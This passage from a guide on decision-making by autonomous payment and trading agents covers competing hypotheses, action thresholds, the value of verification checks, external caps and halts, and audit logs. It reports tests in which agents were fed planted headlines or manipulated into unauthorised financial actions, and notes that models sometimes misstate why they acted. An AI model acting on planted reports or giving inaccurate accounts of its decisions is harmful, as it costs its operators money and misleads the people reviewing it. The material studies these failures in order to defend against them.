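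The analysts considered deception by Iraq when they should have considered deception by Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories would have had to take, and analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. If they explained away all contrary evidence as Iraqi deception, they could never discover that Curveball's account was false.

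### Comparing rival explanations

Heuer designed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from defending their first explanation in this way. He set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA published in 1999. It has eight steps:

1. List the plausible explanations, including the possibility that someone planted the report.
2. List the evidence, including anything that should be there but isn't.
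3. Put both in a table. Take one piece of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each explanation.
4. Remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, and reconsider the list of explanations.
5. Try to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is the leading candidate, even if another has more evidence in its favour.
6. Check whether the result depends on one or two pieces of evidence that could be wrong.
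7. Report how likely each explanation is, not just the winner.
8. Decide what future evidence would change the result.

For the Paris reading, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Real warm air | Faulty sensor | Planted: someone heated the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5°C in 12 minutes in the evening | Against | Fits | Fits |
| No rise at nearby stations | Against | Fits | Fits |
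| Humidity fell at the same time | Fits | Against, if only the thermometer failed | Fits |
| A trader bet 20 times the usual amount | Fits, if the trader had a good forecast | Against | Fits |
| The temperature had reached 18.8°C that afternoon | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Step 4 removes the last row. Readings from the nearby stations almost rule out real warm air, but they don't show whether the cause was a fault or tampering. The humidity and the bet are both evidence for tampering over a fault.

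The count of two against a fault and none against tampering is less decisive than it looks because it ignores how common each explanation is. Sensors probably fail far more often than gamblers heat them. Suppose faults are ten times as common as tampering, and the agent considers only the bet. It estimates an 80% chance of finding such a bet if someone heated the sensor, and a 5% chance if the sensor failed by itself. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 5 = 16, so the odds of tampering rise from 1:10 to 16:10, a probability of about 62%.

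Step 6 makes the evidence of tampering look even weaker. A trader who had seen the first spike on 6 April might have placed a cheap bet on the sensor failing again. If that raises the 5% to 20%, the likelihood ratio falls to 4 and the probability of tampering to 29%. The physical findings that Météo-France cited would raise that probability, but the agent wouldn't have had them that evening.

An agent that needs only the temperature should reject the reading of 21.9°C whether a fault or an attack produced it. The cause matters when the agent decides whether to use the sensor again, because a repair fixes a fault but doesn't deter an attacker.

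### Does the method work?

Intelligence services adopted analysis of competing hypotheses long before anyone had tested it properly, and the tests since have been mostly disappointing. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues published an experiment in which 24 people investigated a real explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe, but only among participants without experience as intelligence analysts.

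David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) asked 50 intelligence analysts to judge how likely a person was to belong to each of several tribes, based on how common certain features were in each tribe. The correct probabilities were known. Half the analysts had recently been trained in the method and used it, while the others worked as they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. They were also less coherent, meaning they did worse at following basic rules such as adding up to 100%.

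A statistical correction helped far more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. An agent can easily do the same with several models' estimates, although averaging will help less if the models make the same mistakes.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), who seem to have studied the same 50 analysts, found that those trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgments less consistent. In an experiment the same year, Martha Whitesmith found no significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the effect of the order in which people received the evidence.

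The studies were small and the training was short, so they don't prove that the method is useless. They also mainly measured bias and accuracy, whereas an agent would use the method mainly to notice planted reports. Software would at least complete every step, but it could still repeat the Curveball analysts' mistake and enter the wall in the table as evidence that fits the story.

The method is useful even without the count, because including "someone planted this" among the explanations prompts an agent to look for evidence that would distinguish a planted report from a true one, such as readings from nearby stations. The agent can then use likelihood ratios to update the odds of each explanation, as in the Paris example. These ratios are often guesses, so it should try several values and treat the result as unsettled if a reasonable change in one of them reverses it.

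## Deciding whether to act, wait or check further

Whether a probability of 95% is high enough depends on what the agent plans to do. For example, an agent that pays a company's bills might have a $10,000 invoice from a regular supplier, then receive an email from the supplier's address with new bank details. Paying today earns a $200 discount, but if the email is a fraud, the $10,000 goes to a thief.

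### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the report is true, G the gain from acting if it is true, and L the loss from acting if it is false. Both amounts compare acting with not acting, which here means paying later without the discount. On average, acting brings in:

p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if:

p > L / (G + L)

For the invoice, the threshold is 10,000 / 10,200, or about 98%. If the email is 95% likely to be genuine, paying at once still loses $310 on average (0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $10,000).

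The threshold can also be very low. Suppose someone warns the agent that a thief has its payment key. Freezing payments costs $200 if the warning is false and saves $10,000 if it is true, so the agent should freeze them if the warning has more than about a 2% chance of being true (200 / 10,200). A rumour can therefore justify freezing payments even when it is far too weak to justify making one.

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) found that the calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis was about 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. This is possibly because doctors seem to feel worse about a death caused by needless treatment than about one caused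 by the disease. An operator who sets an agent's threshold by intuition could be wrong by a similar factor, so it is better to write down G and L.

The rule works only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues describe a test on prediction-market questions in which every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made the overconfidence worse. If an agent claims 98% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, it loses $820 on average each time it pays such an invoice. The probability can also depend on the stakes, since larger invoices attract more fraud.

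### What a check is worth

The agent can phone the supplier on a number it already has. Suppose the call costs $5, exposes 90% of false emails and never rejects a genuine one. The agent pays only if the supplier confirms the new account:

- The email is genuine 95% of the time, and the agent gains $200. This contributes $190 to the average.
- It is false and the call misses the fraud 0.5% of the time, at a loss of $10,000. This takes away $50.
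- It is false and the call exposes the fraud 4.5% of the time. The agent pays nothing.

After subtracting the $5 cost of the call, the average gain is $135. Without the call, the agent should have left the invoice unpaid, but the call makes it worth paying today.

| Probability that the email is genuine | Pay at once | Call first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$1,840 | −$45 | Do neither |
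| 90% | −$820 | $75 | Call |
| 95% | −$310 | $135 | Call |
| 99% | $98 | $183 | Call |
| 99.99% | $199 | $195 | Pay |

Calling is the best choice between about 84% and 99.94%. If m is the share of false reports that the check misses and c is its cost, the two limits are:

lower limit = (m × L + c) / (G + m × L)

upper limit = 1 − c / ((1 − m) × L)

These formulas hold only if the check never rejects a true report. If the call also led the agent to reject 10% of genuine emails, its value at 95% would fall from $135 to $116. Missing more frauds would cost much more, because each missed fraud costs $10,000 and each lost discount only $200.

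A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does. If the agent would pay the invoice regardless of the supplier's answer, calling the supplier would only raise its average loss from $310 to $315. The call would also be wasted if the agent used a phone number from the suspicious email, because the thief will confirm the account.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply this reasoning to facts that an agent has stored, such as a customer's address. An agent can use a 60-day-old address to send routine documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable. They prove that as the possible loss grows, the best choice can change from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check. If the email is 95% likely to be genuine and the gain stays at $200, the agent should pay without calling when the possible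 loss is under about $111, and call first when it is between $111 and $37,000. Above $37,000, even a confirmed email leaves too much risk, so the agent should decline without spending $5 on the call.

The AMV-Guard program estimates the value of each available check before every action. In a simulated environment, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed plan with the same information, and neither allowed a harmful action. Checking everything cost more and had a harmful-action rate of 24%, probably because some facts could not be checked and some checks gave wrong answers. AMV-Guard could decline to act in those cases.

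### When the action can be undone

If the bank can recall a mistaken payment for a $50 fee, L falls from $10,000 to $50 and the threshold falls from 98% to 20%. At 95%, paying at once is now worth $187.50 on average, compared with $184.75 for calling first, so the call is no longer worth making.

But a recall works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose one recall in ten fails and the full $10,000 is lost. The average loss from a false email then rises to $1,045, and the threshold rises to 84%. Calling first is again the better choice, with an average gain of $180, compared with $138 for acting without calling.

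An agent should count an action as reversible only if it knows who would detect an error and how quickly. Selling shares bought by mistake doesn't fully undo the purchase, because the price may have moved. Most blockchain payments can't be undone, although Cronos reversed thousands of blocks after the Tectonic attack.

### What a delay costs and what it corrects

An agent can also check by waiting, but it loses whatever part of the gain disappears in the meantime. Suppose the agent writes to the supplier instead of phoning and gets an equally reliable answer the next day, when the discount has fallen to $120. The average gain is 0.95 × $120 − $50 = $64. This is less than the call is worth but better than nothing, and waiting remains worthwhile as long as at least $53 of the discount is left.

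*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tests models on this trade-off with a game. A prize is hidden in one of several bags, and each look inside a bag shrinks the prize. Suppose there are two bags and each look shrinks the prize by 20%. If one bag has a 90% chance of holding the prize, the player should guess at once, because the expected prize is 0.9, compared with 0.8 after a look. If the chances are equal, looking first raises the expected prize from 0.5 to 0.8.

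Waiting helps only if someone is likely to correct the error during the delay. A correction came quickly in 2013, after hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account. Their false message about explosions at the White House appeared at 1:07 p.m., according to KQED. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136.5 billion in three minutes (Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*). At 1:12 the Associated Press (2013) announced the hack, and prices recovered.

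Waiting five minutes would have avoided the mistake, but it would have meant selling late if the explosions had been real. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the message never appeared on the agency's own news wire, so an agent with access to the wire could have doubted it immediately.

A short wait would have made things worse in April 2025, when a false headline about a tariff pause spread. The times below come from GBH (2025) and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

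| Time | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | Asked on Fox News about a 90-day pause, Kevin Hassett answers that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide" |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a small account on X, posts that Trump is considering a pause |
| About 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats it |
| 10:15 | A CNBC anchor reads it out and promises to look for the source |
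| 10:18 | CNBC shows it in an on-screen banner |
| 10:20 | Reuters reports it, citing CNBC |

An agent that waited nine minutes and counted outlets would have become more confident each time another outlet copied the claim. It could have settled the matter by reading the 8:30 interview, or by waiting for the White House's denial or CNBC's on-air correction, which came within about 20 minutes of CNBC's first report, according to PolitiFact. While an agent waits, it should therefore look for the original statement and for a denial from someone in a position to know.

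By then the opportunity to trade would have gone. Stocks swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, a period that starts before the earliest post reporters found. The headline may have circulated privately first, since Hammer Capital's owner claimed to have it from "trading desks". An agent that can't verify such a headline within minutes has to accept missing some real events.

Waiting helps only if someone is looking for the error. For example, a forged invoice is no easier to recognise the next day unless someone has contacted the supplier.

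### Limits that work when the agent is wrong

Every calculation so far depends on the agent's estimate of p. Limits on its actions should still hold when that estimate is badly wrong, so ordinary code outside the model has to enforce them. Ren and colleagues describe a test with 36 attempts to get an agent to take unauthorised financial actions. An agent that could act directly accepted all 36, and one with rules in its prompt accepted 20. When the model could only propose an action and separate code checked it, none of the 36 got through, while all eight legitimate actions did.

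The simplest limit is a cap on the size of each position or payment. When Wang and Saxena tested an agent with planted news, each false item led it to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. A $1,000 cap would have limited the damage whatever the agent believed, though tight caps also block good trades. An attacker can get around a cap on single payments by causing many small ones, so the agent also needs a cap on the total per day and per source.

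An agent can also keep the amount it could lose from an oracle's false data below what it would cost to corrupt the oracle. This limit fails if many others rely on the same oracle, because an attacker could profit from all of them at once.

Price bounds reject values outside a plausible range, but a wrong bound can do the damage it is supposed to prevent. The lending platform Aave accepts wstETH, a token whose exchange rate against ether rises slowly as it earns interest. To stop anyone from inflating that rate, Aave caps it at a past rate plus an allowance for growth since that date. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains how the cap went wrong on 10 March 2026:

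1. A program tried to update the past rate from 1.157 to 1.228, the rate of a week earlier.
2. The contract let this figure rise by only 3% every three days, so it stored 1.192.
3. No such limit applied to the date, which the program set to a week earlier as planned.
4. The contract added a week's growth to a rate that was too low, and got a cap of about 1.194.
5. The cap was about 2.85% below the true rate, and Aave used it as the price.

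Loans with thin safety margins suddenly looked unsafe. Liquidators repay such loans and receive the collateral at a discount, and they took about $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts. Aave's users lost money because two safety limits conflicted, even though the market price was normal.

The *Post-Mortem* by LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, points out that this was the program's first update and that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the error. Even comparing the new cap with the current rate would have revealed it. LlamaRisk has an interest in this conclusion because it wants the power to approve such updates, but the arithmetic supports it.

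A lower bound can fail in the same way. When the LUNA token collapsed in May 2022, Chainlink's feed stopped at its built-in minimum of $0.107, while the market price fell to about $0.01. People could then deposit LUNA at the lending platform Venus for about ten times its value and borrow against it. Venus noticed after four hours, took almost two more to pause, and was left with a shortfall of about $14.2 million. Chainlink had intended the minimum to protect against flash crashes and manipulation, according to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*. When a price reaches a bound, the agent should stop using the feed rather than treat the bound as the price.

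A halt stops all new actions when something looks wrong, such as a sudden price fall or too large a difference between sources. It shouldn't depend on the model, which may be slow or may treat a false report as true. But halting isn't always safe. A borrower's agent that stops during a crash can't add collateral and may lose what it has already deposited.

A human approver can notice what the agent missed, but that person's time costs money. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent ask a question only when the answer is likely to improve its action enough to justify the interruption. People who are asked too often start approving requests without reading them. They can also make the same mistakes as the agent. CNBC put the tariff headline on screen because an employee mistakenly thought someone had confirmed it. The approver should therefore see the evidence and its sources, not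 just the agent's summary.

### Fifteen trading agents and one fake headline

Published designs for trading agents mostly lack these limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 of them. No paper described a halt that works without waiting for the language model, and none combined a record of where news came from with a check against other sources. Seven designs had published code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Systems built from these designs may have controls that the published descriptions leave out, but anyone who copies a design has to add those controls.

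A halt shouldn't wait for the model, which can take too long to decide. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration, while the plunge after the Associated Press hijack was over in three minutes.

The researchers measured the effect of the missing controls by giving three 2026 models 300 shares in a company and an unsourced headline about an investigation into its accounts. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold in every case, and OpenAI's sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all the shares.

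The researchers also replayed the 2013 White House message. When the message named Barack Obama, Google's model sold in 28% of cases and often identified it as the old hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", the model sold in 96% of cases. OpenAI's model nearly always held its shares and usually replied that the message needed confirmation.

The researchers then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same choices as these models. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a fall of at least 5% in every run. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents that behave like DeepSeek's model. In the right-hand column, a large outside seller starts the crash.

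| Control | After the fake headline | After the outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic ten-minute halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Requiring agents to check a second source almost eliminated the effect of the fake headline but did not help when agents reacted to prices. The check also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, for instance because a second outlet had copied the first, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. The headline never triggered the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks, because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes.

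The halt also stopped trading in calm hours, on average 0.6 times an hour with agents like DeepSeek's and 2.4 times with agents like Google's. A stop-loss, which sells automatically after a set loss, was far worse than having no control. With stop-losses, the price fell by more than half in 400 of the 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales triggered the next. An agent that reaches its loss limit should therefore stop trading rather than sell everything.

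The simulated market was thin, and selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. Crashing a deeper market takes more agents. The result also depends on the agents acting at nearly the same time. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. The simulation is better evidence that the controls are useful than of how likely such a crash is.

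Conventional trading firms already need similar controls. US rules require brokers to block orders above preset limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

### One payment from start to finish

The agent with the $10,000 invoice would go through these steps:

1. It confirms that the email came from the supplier's real domain and that the invoice matches an order. A thief with access to the supplier's mailbox could also pass this check.
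2. It finds a letter on the supplier's headed paper attached to the email. The letter came by the same route, so it doesn't count as a second source.
3. It looks up earlier notices of new bank details that passed the same checks. Of the last 200, 190 were genuine, which gives a probability of 95%.
4. It considers who would gain. Thieves prefer large invoices, so the real figure could be as low as 90%.
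5. It compares its choices. Calling the supplier is best at both 90% and 95%, so the agent doesn't need a more precise estimate.
6. It calls the number on file, and the supplier confirms the new account. Someone would wrongly confirm a false account one time in ten, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10. The probability rises from 95% to 99.5%, or from 90% to 98.9%, and both are above the 98% threshold.
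7. It proposes the payment. Separate code holds any first payment over $1,000 to a new account until a person has seen the email and the record of the call. The person approves, and the agent pays in time for the discount.

If nobody had answered the phone that day, the agent would have let the $200 go.

### The log

The agent should record each decision in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct it.

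| What to record | For the invoice |
|---|---|
| Each report, its source and its time of arrival | The email, with the attached letter marked as part of it |
| The probability and the evidence for it | 95%, from 190 genuine notices out of 200 |
| The gain, the loss and the threshold | $200, $10,000 and 98% |
| Each check and its result | A call to the number on file, which confirmed the account |
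| The versions of the model and its instructions | Those in use that day |
| The limits applied and who gave approval | The hold on new accounts, and the approver's name |
| The outcome, from a record the agent doesn't control | The supplier's receipt and the bank statement |

The log can also include the agent's explanation of its decision, but Ren and colleagues treat this as weak evidence because models sometimes misstate why they acted. Rerunning the decision isn't a reliable check either. In one study they cite, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. US brokers already have to keep electronic records either in a form that can't be overwritten or with a trail that can restore the original.

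The agent can use the log to correct its probabilities. If it assigned a 95% probability to each of 200 reports and only 176 were true, it should treat its next 95% estimate as 88%. For the invoice, calling first would still be the best choice, but its value would fall from $135 to $51.

The relevant test here is whether the report was true, not whether the action made money, because a trade based on a false headline can still be profitable by luck. Ren and colleagues review one set of attacks on trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so investigating only the losses would have missed many of the compromised decisions.

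When a report turns out to be false, reviewers should also be able to use the log to find every later decision that relied on it. Ren and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent reads an altered headline about the chipmaker Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. Relying on that belief, it buys shares two days later and again two days after that. A reviewer couldn't connect these purchases to the headline if the log listed only the news the agent read each day. The log would also need to list the stored beliefs behind each order, so that the reviewer could trace both purchases to the headline and see that an unrelated bond trade needs no review.

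As with its ratings of sources, the agent should also follow up some of the reports it rejected, or it will gradually become too cautious.
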